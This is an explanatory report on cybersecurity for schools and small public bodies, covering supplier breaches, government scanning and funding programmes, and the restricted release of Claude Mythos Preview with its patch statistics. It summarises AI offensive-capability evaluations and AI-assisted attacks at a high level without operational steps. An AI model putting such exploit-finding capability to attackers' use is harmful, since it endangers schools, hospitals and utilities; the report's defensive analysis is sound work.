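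It is unclear whether ShinyHunters used AI to find the two flaws. Even if it did, restricting AI would probably not have helped much, because people have been finding cross-site scripting flaws by hand and with simple scanners for more than 20 years. The group was also experienced, having claimed an earlier break-in at Instructure in September 2025, when it tricked its way into the company's customer database. AI might have been more useful to the defender, since Instructure had a week to search Canvas's code for flaws similar to the first, and models do that kind of work well.

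### Attacks on a single institution

In February 2023 a ransomware gang attacked Minneapolis Public Schools, a district with about 36,000 pupils, and demanded $1 million. The district refused to pay and restored its systems from backups, as security advisers recommend. This got its schools running again but could not keep the stolen files secret. The gang then published more than 300,000 files, including detailed reports of sexual assaults on pupils, the Associated Press reported that July.

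The leak was probably worse for the children affected than anything in the Canvas data, but it involved only one district, and no other school had to disconnect anything. AI is very unlikely to have mattered, because the attack came less than three months after the release of ChatGPT.

In June 2026, weeks after the Canvas breach, ShinyHunters stole data from the University of Nottingham's own student records system. Monitoring services found up to 450,000 email addresses in the stolen data, some of them duplicates, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Significant’ amount of data stolen in Nottingham cyberattack*. BushidoToken (2026), in *UK Cybercrime Journal*, links the theft to a wider campaign in which the group exploited a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software.

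Nottingham had kept its records out of a shared platform like Canvas and still suffered from a supplier's mistake. Instructure could fix Canvas for everyone at once, but each institution that runs PeopleSoft itself has to install Oracle's patch, which causes delays. Restricting AI might have delayed the campaign if the gang relied on a leading model to find the flaw, since previously unknown flaws in large business systems are harder to find than cross-site scripting flaws. Nobody outside the gang seems to know whether it relied on one.

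### One supplier or a thousand districts

Suppose 1,000 districts each run their own system, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any given year. On average, 20 districts a year will lose data. If they all move to one supplier with a 1% annual chance of a breach, the average falls to 10. In most years no district loses data, but about once a century all 1,000 lose it together.

Suppose a better login check halves the chance of a breach. If 30% of the separate districts install it in the first year, the average falls from 20 to 17. The supplier can install it once and cut the average from 10 to 5. The supplier's advantage in speed doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

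The 1% figure is doubtful. A supplier can afford a security team, but attackers will also work harder to breach it because it gives them access to 1,000 districts instead of one. PowerSchool and Instructure both had professional security staff, and both failed in fairly ordinary ways. A breach at a supplier can also cause more harm than separate breaches at the same number of schools, because every school needs help in the same week.

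Pressure on one supplier, like a repair by one, can help many schools at once. In its 2025 letter to Canada's federal privacy commissioner, PowerSchool promised evidence of better monitoring and narrower access rights by the end of that year, and an independent assessment of its security by March 2026. One regulator obtained these commitments for schools across the country. Otherwise, each school board would have had to renegotiate its own contract, which the Ontario commissioner also had to recommend. The weakness is that PowerSchool made the commitments voluntarily and only after the theft.

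Securing the suppliers would still leave districts with a lot to protect. The attackers in Minneapolis did not need PowerSchool or Canvas, and districts will keep running their own email, payroll and file servers.

### The FCC's pilot programme

The US government's main experiment in hardening school districts directly is an FCC pilot programme. It offers up to $200 million over three years, according to *Cybersecurity Pilot Program*, a web page from USAC, the company that administers it. The money can pay for advanced firewalls, security software for individual computers, login protection such as multi-factor authentication, and outside monitoring for signs of an attack.

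Schools and libraries submitted 2,734 applications for a total of $3.7 billion, according to THE Journal's *FCC Reports Strong Interest in Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2024). That was more than 18 times the available funding. Applicants had a reason to ask for plenty, so the total doesn't measure what they needed, but the thousands of applications show that many districts want protection they can't afford. In January 2025 the FCC chose 707 participants: 645 schools and districts, 50 libraries and 12 groups of applicants, according to THE Journal's *FCC Cybersecurity Pilot Participants Selected* (2025).

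If the FCC spends the whole budget, each participant will receive an average of about $283,000, or $94,000 a year. This average mixes single schools with huge districts, so the programme's spending limit is more informative. A district may spend up to $13.60 per pupil a year, or $15,000 if that is more. The subsidy covers 20% to 90% of the cost, with higher rates for poorer districts. For the district with 6,000 pupils, the limit is $81,600 a year. At the same rate, covering the roughly 49 million pupils in American public schools would cost about $670 million a year, including the districts' share. The FCC acknowledged that the pilot could not pay for everything that even the selected participants needed.

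The money has been slow to arrive. The first funding decisions came on 17 December 2025, 11 months after the selection, and totalled over $18.7 million, according to USAC's *Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026). Harrington's *Second Wave of E-rate Cyber Pilot Decisions* (2026) reports that by 28 January 2026 the programme had committed $28.1 million, or 14% of its budget, to 191 applicants. That comes to about $147,000 each. The delay was not due to a lack of requests, since participants had by then asked for $157.6 million, according to Funds For Learning, a consultancy that helps schools apply for such subsidies.

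These spending figures don't show whether anyone is safer. The FCC could find out by comparing participants with some of the roughly 2,000 applicants it turned down. Both groups wanted the money, so the comparison would be fairer than one with districts that never applied, although the FCC did not choose participants at random. It would need to count attacks the same way in both groups, because a district with new monitoring will notice more of them.

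The pilot would have done very little against the two supplier breaches. In Ontario, the PowerSchool attacker never entered the school boards' own networks, and a school firewall could not have stopped code from running in an Instructure employee's browser. The programme's products suit attacks like the one on Minneapolis much better. Prothero reports that it is unclear what will happen after the first round of grants. The pilot is one of the few federal programmes for school security to survive recent cuts, which also ended federal funding for a free service for sharing information about threats.

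### AI in attacks on schools

Most claims about AI and attacks on schools are predictions. The EdWeek Research Center, part of the newspaper Education Week, surveyed 499 teachers, principals and district leaders in December 2025 and January 2026. Langreo reports that 51% expected AI to make attacks on their schools or districts more severe over the next year. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is at least four percentage points, so the share among all educators could be below half, and few teachers are in a position to know how attackers work.

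Prothero reports that 60% of the district technology leaders surveyed by their association, CoSN, in autumn 2025 said that AI would lead to new forms of attack. This is a forecast, and it doesn't show how many attacks or how much damage they expect.

The experts Prothero interviewed describe plausible ways AI helps attackers. It can write a phishing email in good American English, imitate a superintendent's style or voice, and search public documents to find which companies a district pays and who signs the cheques. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology says that one unskilled person could now potentially do the work of a ransomware gang. His claim fits the case of the novice who broke into 14 companies with Claude and Codex, but it doesn't measure what has happened to schools. In the PowerSchool case, a teenager was able to do enormous damage with one stolen password.

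A rise in attacks would not be enough to show that AI had an effect, since schools also keep putting more of their data online. A school that finds a convincing fake email cannot tell who or what wrote it.

Restricting the most capable models would do little to stop such emails, because much weaker models can write them. Hardening is cheaper. Pete Just of CoSN advises districts to teach staff that they can always check with a manager before making a payment, however urgent it seems, and to agree on code words for phone and video calls. Both measures work as well against a cloned voice as against a human impersonator.

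Schools have had less success using AI for defence. William Brackett, technology director of a district near Chicago with 5,500 pupils, told Langreo that general-purpose models had sometimes sent his team after false leads and lost track when analysing large logs of internet traffic. AI features built into the security products the district already used were often more reliable. Better models have since come out, but districts still need staff to run them.

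## Shared security services for small institutions

Many town governments, small hospitals and water utilities have nobody who could run an AI security tool or judge its results. In a 2024 survey of local governments, 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports state and local governments, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have one person for all its IT and security work. Institutions that can't hire their own security team can share one. The US and UK governments have run or paid for central services that scan, warn or certify thousands of organisations, and some of these services have published results.

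### When attackers have time for small targets

Ee and Kraprayoon warn that cheaper attacks could quickly end the security through obscurity that has protected weak targets. A criminal looking for money has a reason to attack only if

$$p \times r > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $r$ is the money a success brings in and $c$ is the cost of trying. Take a town that would pay $20,000 and an attack with a 5% chance of working. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so a gang that needs two weeks of skilled work for it will look elsewhere. At $50 an attempt, roughly what the AI-driven campaign of October 2026 cost per company, the town becomes a good target.

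To make the attack unprofitable again, the town would have to cut the chance of success from 5% to below 0.25%. Halving the chance would still halve the town's expected loss, but it would no longer deter the gang. A restriction on AI that doubled the gang's cost to $100 wouldn't deter it either.

The inequality leaves out the work that follows a break-in, such as negotiating the ransom and laundering the money. The FortiBleed gang was still ranking its victims by revenue in 2026. Small institutions will probably lose the protection of obscurity gradually, starting with those that are easiest to extort.

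### Tools and people

Access to a model does little by itself, so Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme with three parts, which they call triage, translation and distribution.

Triage means deciding whom to help first. A government could start with companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers and firms that manage security for others, or with the sectors where an attack would do the most damage, such as energy, water, transport and communications. Repair time matters too, since a power grid with good fail-safes may recover in hours, while a damaged water plant can take days. The town hall of a community with 4,000 residents would come near the end of any list ranked by potential damage, but it would get help early if its IT supplier did. Relying on suppliers is also risky, as the PowerSchool breach showed.

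Translation means turning a model into a tool that works in a particular kind of hospital or water plant. The main American example is UPGRADE, a programme through which the health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch vulnerabilities in hospitals. It brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff. One team is building digital twins, software copies of a whole hospital's systems, on which staff can test a patch before installing it on a real scanner or ventilator. Few small hospitals have spare equipment for such tests, so digital twins could remove one of the main reasons they patch late.

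Distribution means getting the tools installed and used. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments pay for engineers to work on site at hospitals and utilities, perhaps through a national service scheme like AmeriCorps. Higher pay alone would not solve the shortage of skilled staff soon, because training them could take years. Distribution is also the hardest part to scale, because an engineer can work at only one hospital at a time, whereas other hospitals can get copies of a tool for very little money once UPGRADE has built it.

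### Warnings about ransomware

CISA's Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which began in late 2022, requires much less of the institution. CISA looks for internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use, and contacts the owners. Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt, in *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*, report that CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023. After 852 of them (49%), the owner patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline.

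Government bodies, including schools and federal agencies, received 641 of the warnings, healthcare organisations 440 and water utilities only 10. The low count is weak evidence that water utilities are secure, because the pilot covers only flaws linked to ransomware. SecurityWeek reported that intruders got into dozens of water systems in Minnesota in 2026, and that CISA urged utilities to lock down controllers reachable from the internet.

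The 49% figure could be too high or too low. Emily Austin of Censys, a company that scans the internet, told CIO Dive that it was unclear how CISA counted devices that are offline during one scan and online again later. If CISA counted these as fixed, the true share is lower. But a scan from outside may miss protections the owner has added inside the network.

A larger problem is that some owners would have fixed the flaw without a warning, just as many Mirai infections disappeared without one in the quarantine trial. CISA published no comparison group, so its warnings could account for anywhere from very little to nearly all of the 49%. If its staff can't contact every owner on the same day, CISA could measure the effect cheaply by randomizing the order. It could then check whether the owners contacted first had fixed more flaws by the time staff reached the rest.

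About half of the devices apparently stayed vulnerable even after the government warned their owners directly. One reason, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told CIO Dive, is that a security fix can interrupt pumps and operating theatres, which have to keep running. Another likely reason is that some warnings reached offices where nobody knew what to do with them. CISA's regional staff follow up with the owners, and that help may be more useful to a small hospital than the warning.

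A separate CISA programme warns organisations after a ransomware gang has broken in but before it has encrypted anything. CISA's *2024 Year in Review* reports 3,368 such warnings in two years, 2,131 of them in 2024 up to November. The recipients included hospitals, local governments and hundreds of school districts. In the harm equation, these warnings lower the loss per success, provided the recipients respond in time. AI agents that work around the clock could shorten the time between entry and encryption, which would make the warnings harder to act on.

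### Free scans

Any American organisation can also sign up for CISA's free vulnerability scanning. CISA's computers regularly check the organisation's internet addresses, note which devices and services respond, and look for known flaws. The organisation gets a weekly report with recommendations and doesn't have to install any equipment. The scans also pick up devices put online by accident, so an owner could learn about an open management page like those in the FortiGate campaign, though the scans would not reveal a reused password.

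More than 7,600 organisations had enrolled when Radesky and colleagues wrote, and CISA had found over three million known vulnerabilities for them since 2022. That averages about 400 each, although large organisations presumably account for most of the vulnerabilities. Radesky and colleagues add that participants typically reduce their "risk and exposure" by 40% within 12 months, and that most improve in the first 90 days.

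The 40% probably reflects real repairs, but it measures exposed flaws, not break-ins. There is also no comparison with organisations that did not enrol. Those that enrolled had already decided to improve their security, and the first report may list years of neglected problems, some of them easy to fix.

Low enrolment limits the benefit more than any doubt about the 40% figure does. WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, counted 165 enrolled water and wastewater utilities in July 2023, out of about 168,000 systems, or roughly one in a thousand. Many of the others are tiny and may have little equipment online, but the utilities that most need a free scan are the least likely to have anyone who has heard of it. Enrolling every utility by default, with a right to opt out, would probably do more than improving the scans.

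### Blocking malicious addresses

A filtering service needs even less attention from the user. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address. If the lookup service blocks addresses known to be malicious, a clerk who clicks on a phishing link gets an error page, and malware already on the computer may be unable to reach its controller.

CISA stopped 2.62 billion malicious connections on federal civilian networks in 2025 and 371 million within critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*. These counts are a poor measure of harm because one infected computer may try to reach its controller thousands of times a day, and each try could count as a block. Comparing infections per thousand computers with and without the filter would be more useful. Filtering also works only on addresses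 that somebody has already identified, so attackers who use AI to set up new sites quickly may get around it more often.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for organisations of any size. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organisation's self-assessment, and a higher level adds a technical test. According to the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview, organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims.

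A minister cited the same figure in October 2024 as proof that the scheme works, in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. It is not proof, because of selection bias. Organisations choose whether to apply, and careful ones are more likely to do so. A firm that applies for a security certificate probably also trains its staff and replaces old computers, and would have made fewer claims anyway. The comparison mixes the two effects:

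$$\text{observed ratio} = \text{effect of certification} \times \text{difference without certification}$$

Certified organisations make 92% fewer claims, an observed ratio of 0.08. How much of that reduction is due to certification depends on how often the same organisations would have claimed without it.

| Claims certified organisations would have made anyway, relative to others | Reduction due to certification |
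|---|---|
| The same number | 92% |
| Half as many | 84% |
| One fifth as many | 60% |
| One tenth as many | 20% |

Careful firms would have to be extremely different from the rest to explain the whole result, so a substantial benefit seems likely, though 92% is too uncertain to plan on. Differences in size and industry could also distort the comparison. So could the free insurance policy that many certification providers include, because a small firm may forget it has one and not claim on it.

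CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. This comparison is better because it removes differences in what the insurance covers, though not in how careful the policyholders are. A fairer test would offer free certification to small charities or clinics by lottery and compare all those offered it with all those who missed out.

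The scheme has also reached very few organisations. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate at the end of February 2024. With so few holders, the scheme could not have changed the national number of attacks much even if it worked perfectly, so the record levels of attacks on British organisations during its first decade do not show that it failed.

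### Federal funding since 2025

Shared services are cheap for each organisation they cover, but the US government has withdrawn from several. The Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which alerts state and local governments when one of them sees a new kind of attack. The federal government subsidised MS-ISAC for 21 years, and Cybersecurity Dive describes it as essential for places that could not afford the leading security companies.

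The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that in March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half the budget, from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The rest of the centre's federal money ended that September. More than 18,500 public bodies had used its services for free. Its budget of around $20 million came to about $1,100 a year for each of them, far less than the cost of one employee.

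CISA called this the planned end of an agreement and offered grants, free tools and expertise instead. But the grant programme it listed first expired in the same month. The Center for Internet Security then covered more than $1 million a month itself while it set up paid membership, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. Sixteen states have since bought memberships for every level of government within their borders. Elsewhere, a town has to pay the fee from its own budget. If the poorest places drop out, the remaining members are also less protected, because they no longer hear about attacks that start there.

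The expired programme, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, required states to direct 80% of the money to local services. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reports that a bill to fund it through 2033 advanced in the House but stalled in the Senate. In June a coalition of state and local associations asked for $300 million for one year, roughly the programme's earlier average. By November, technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were citing AI-powered attacks as a reason to renew it, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). They would be asking for the money in any case, but the programme's expiry did leave a gap in funding.

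FEMA, the emergency agency that administers the grants states had already received, at first barred spending them on MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 it allowed spending on individual services but not on membership fees that bundle several together, because it could not judge whether a bundle's price was reasonable (SC Media, *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding*, 2026). The Center for Internet Security has since announced that grants can pay for membership as well. The earlier rule against bundles worked against the smallest recipients, because a bundle is the easiest thing for a town with one IT employee to buy.

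CISA's own free services have shrunk too. In September 2026 it dropped six security assessments for infrastructure operators because of its workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported after the November elections that the agency had cut nearly a third of its staff and was trying to hire again. Bennie Thompson, the Democrat in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, plans to extend the grants and improve support for water utilities. CISA (2025) acknowledges that some shared services for hospitals and utilities also depend on yearly decisions by Congress. A hospital that has replaced its own arrangements with a free service may lose that service at short notice.

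### Basics or better models

Several security experts think small organisations don't need the most capable AI. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that most small and medium-sized companies can't get the leading American models because of high costs and changing access rules. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC advises them to concentrate on the fundamentals: who can open which data, how people log in and how quickly known flaws get fixed.

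Verizon's 2026 figures mostly support this. At least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those involved an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. A tool for finding flaws would therefore do little against most of the recorded attacks on small companies. Keeping the best flaw-finding models away from attackers would likewise affect at most about a quarter of these incidents, and probably fewer, since many attackers use flaws that are already public. AI can also help attackers with the other three quarters, but some of those attacks, such as phishing, don't need the best models.

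Nearly all companies have fewer than 1,000 employees, but they account for a smaller share of recorded incidents. This is probably both because attackers still prefer larger victims and because attacks on small ones often go uncounted. An increase in attacks on very small organisations could therefore be slow to appear in such data.

The other advice in the article suits software companies better than towns. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, says companies can already search their own code for flaws with cheaper models. A town government typically has no code of its own to search. Adamski's fundamentals would help it more, but the town's one IT employee may not have time for them.

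Ee and Kraprayoon's list of useful AI tools covers many of the same fundamentals, including inventorying equipment, correcting settings and identifying which patches matter. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can do this work for people who don't have time for it. Two schemes from 2026 could provide some evidence on this.

In June, Anthropic invited states and other government agencies to join a group that would use its Mythos model for defence, and offered $100,000 in credits, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). The company capped the group at 100 members. If every member received the full amount, the credits would be worth $10 million, the same sum that CISA cut from MS-ISAC in March 2025. But they would reach only about one public body for every 185 that used MS-ISAC, and they would cover computing but not the people needed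 to act on the results.

The Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced a pilot in September that is closer to what Ee and Kraprayoon want. State, local and tribal governments will use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm, prioritize and help repair vulnerabilities. It is too early for results. A good test would be whether an office with one IT employee fixes more vulnerabilities, and sooner, than a similar office without the tool. The number of vulnerabilities found will be easier to publish but less informative, since CISA's free scans already find millions.

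## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's offer to the states came late in a larger effort. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access instead, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The restriction was meant to allow time for hardening, and the results so far give some idea of how well each strategy worked.

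### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let anybody crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

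Anthropic expected other developers to build comparable models soon. It admitted in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. A general release would have given attackers and defenders access on the same day, but defenders would have needed longer to benefit because patches take time to write and install.

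Project Glasswing, the programme for the selected users, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the arrangement as differential access for a few major technology companies.

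### How capable the model was

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap forward is much stronger for exploiting.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two benchmarks led by academic researchers. One used 41 flaws, all patched by then, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Each model received a description of the flaw's fix and had to build a working attack. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in the same set-up. On the other benchmark, with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit, it succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Cheng and most of the co-authors work for Anthropic, but the first benchmark's creators checked the company's results and transcripts.

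Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Axios had reported in May, in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), that a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 looked as strong as Mythos Preview in outside tests. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the older benchmarks were so easy that they couldn't separate the best models.

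The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later also completed the institute's other simulation, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

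The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access. Many school districts have networks like this. The FortiGate attacker of February kept failing at the same stage, after gaining access, so withholding the model may have given weak targets some direct protection, regardless of how the software repairs went.

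### The dispute over finding flaws

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that Anthropic refuses to release the details others would need to check its claims.

Publicly recorded flaws increased sharply. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June, its count was over 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the announcement. But these organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, so an older model with the same budget might also have found many of the flaws. The startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than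 finding it.

The data-transfer tool cURL was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. cURL's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found more than earlier tools had. Still, he and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, noticed few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be the model's main advantage for defenders, since people have to check every report.

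Schneier is right that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claims without the data, but the same is true of his denial. Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws on the grounds that they would help attackers. As a compromise, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its description of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are public, anybody can check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic did not invent the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was serious.

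If Epoch AI is right, restricting the release kept attackers from using the skill at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead, and the defenders' results may be due as much to the credits as to the model.

### From candidate to patch

Most Glasswing partners search their own software and do not publish what they find. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the work, which Anthropic scans itself.

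By 22 May, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, which may or may not be real, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. At the second rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity.

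Anthropic then reports flaws privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the May totals for all levels of severity, and the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
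| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the share of checked findings that reviewers judged valid had risen to 94.2%. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that share includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach them.

Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know better how people use their software, but they may also be tempted to play down its flaws.

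Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and is the most persistent critic of the project's numbers. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure to a wider audience. The count comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, where many entries still contain little more than a fingerprint. The dashboard's total of 629 is probably closer to the truth, but Garrity had already pointed out a similar mismatch in September, and Anthropic could do more to explain it.

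VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence against the claims of danger. But attackers use only a small share of all known vulnerabilities, and these were only months old. Few attacks would also be expected if defenders were succeeding in fixing flaws before attackers learned of them.

### Why 12% is too pessimistic

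Dividing patches by reports makes maintainers look slower than they are. Suppose a company reports 100 flaws a month and the maintainers fix every one exactly three months later. After six months, the company has reported 600 flaws and the maintainers have fixed 300. The ratio is 50%, even though they eventually fix every flaw. If the number of reports grows each month, as Anthropic's did, the ratio is even lower.

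The software industry normally gives developers 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were less than 90 days old. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself. Some reports are wrong and will never lead to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

Most of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May probably still had no patch on 2 November, more than five months later. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the patches were presumably for later reports, which would make the share lower. It could be higher if there were many unannounced fixes or if the May total included many duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its counts.

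Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to 4,500. When maintainers do fix a severe flaw, it takes them two weeks on average, but they receive more reports than they can handle. In May, several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

### From a patch to a school

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, but Anthropic notes that this does not mean the fix is widely installed. One of the most serious flaws was in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use to encrypt connections. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine and set up a perfect copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have fixed wolfSSL, but device makers still have to include the new version in an update, and owners have to install that update.

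That last step can take a long time. Nearly all the Glasswing flaws are outside CISA's catalog because nobody is known to have used them in an attack, and Edwards found a median repair time of 621 days for such flaws. At that pace, in early 2028, half of the affected machines would still lack a patch released in May 2026. Owners may install updates faster now, and programs that update themselves get patched sooner.

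### Volunteers and companies

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster than most open-source projects. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it. Firefox normally updates itself, so schools get the fixes without having to install them.

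Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and suggests repairs. In the first three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who get the report from outside. It doesn't say how many flaws customers found but didn't patch, so the share repaired can't be calculated.

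Those 2,100 patches were made using Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available. Defenders could therefore do a great deal without the restricted model, as long as they had staff to act on the results.

The newest partner figures are larger and harder to assess. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Only some partners answered the survey behind this figure, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate assumes the other partners had similar results, but partners with impressive results may have been more likely to answer. More importantly, Anthropic has not said how many of the verified flaws the partners have fixed.

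Anthropic has been more specific about its own systems, in which it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is almost 30 times the number of patches in all the open-source projects on its dashboard, though an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in widely used software.

AI can also write patches, and many partners use Mythos Preview for this. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, quotes a leading Linux developer, at first a sceptic, who called some AI-written patches "pretty good". Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner that received part of the donations. The Hacker News cites research in which two security companies found that AI-written patches can introduce new risks, so a maintainer still has to review each one.

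Two recent changes could put more pressure on volunteers. In October, Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a service that sends projects AI-written reports that no human has checked. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that only projects that opt in receive them. By VulnCheck's count, cURL had rejected 19 of its first 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. Other projects will probably get more out of the service, since people have searched few programs as thoroughly as cURL. From January 2027, Anthropic also plans to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes severe flaws. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaws with their own models, but volunteers won't have any more free time to meet it.

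### Proving that software has no flaws

Searching for flaws one at a time never shows how many are left, but formal verification can, within limits. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, with another program checking every step of the proof. In the past this took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many programs share.

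The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests cover only the inputs they try. Claude turned them into general statements that the library will not crash or misuse its memory on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and then proved those statements. Memory errors are common and serious flaws, since an attacker can often use them to run code on the victim's machine.

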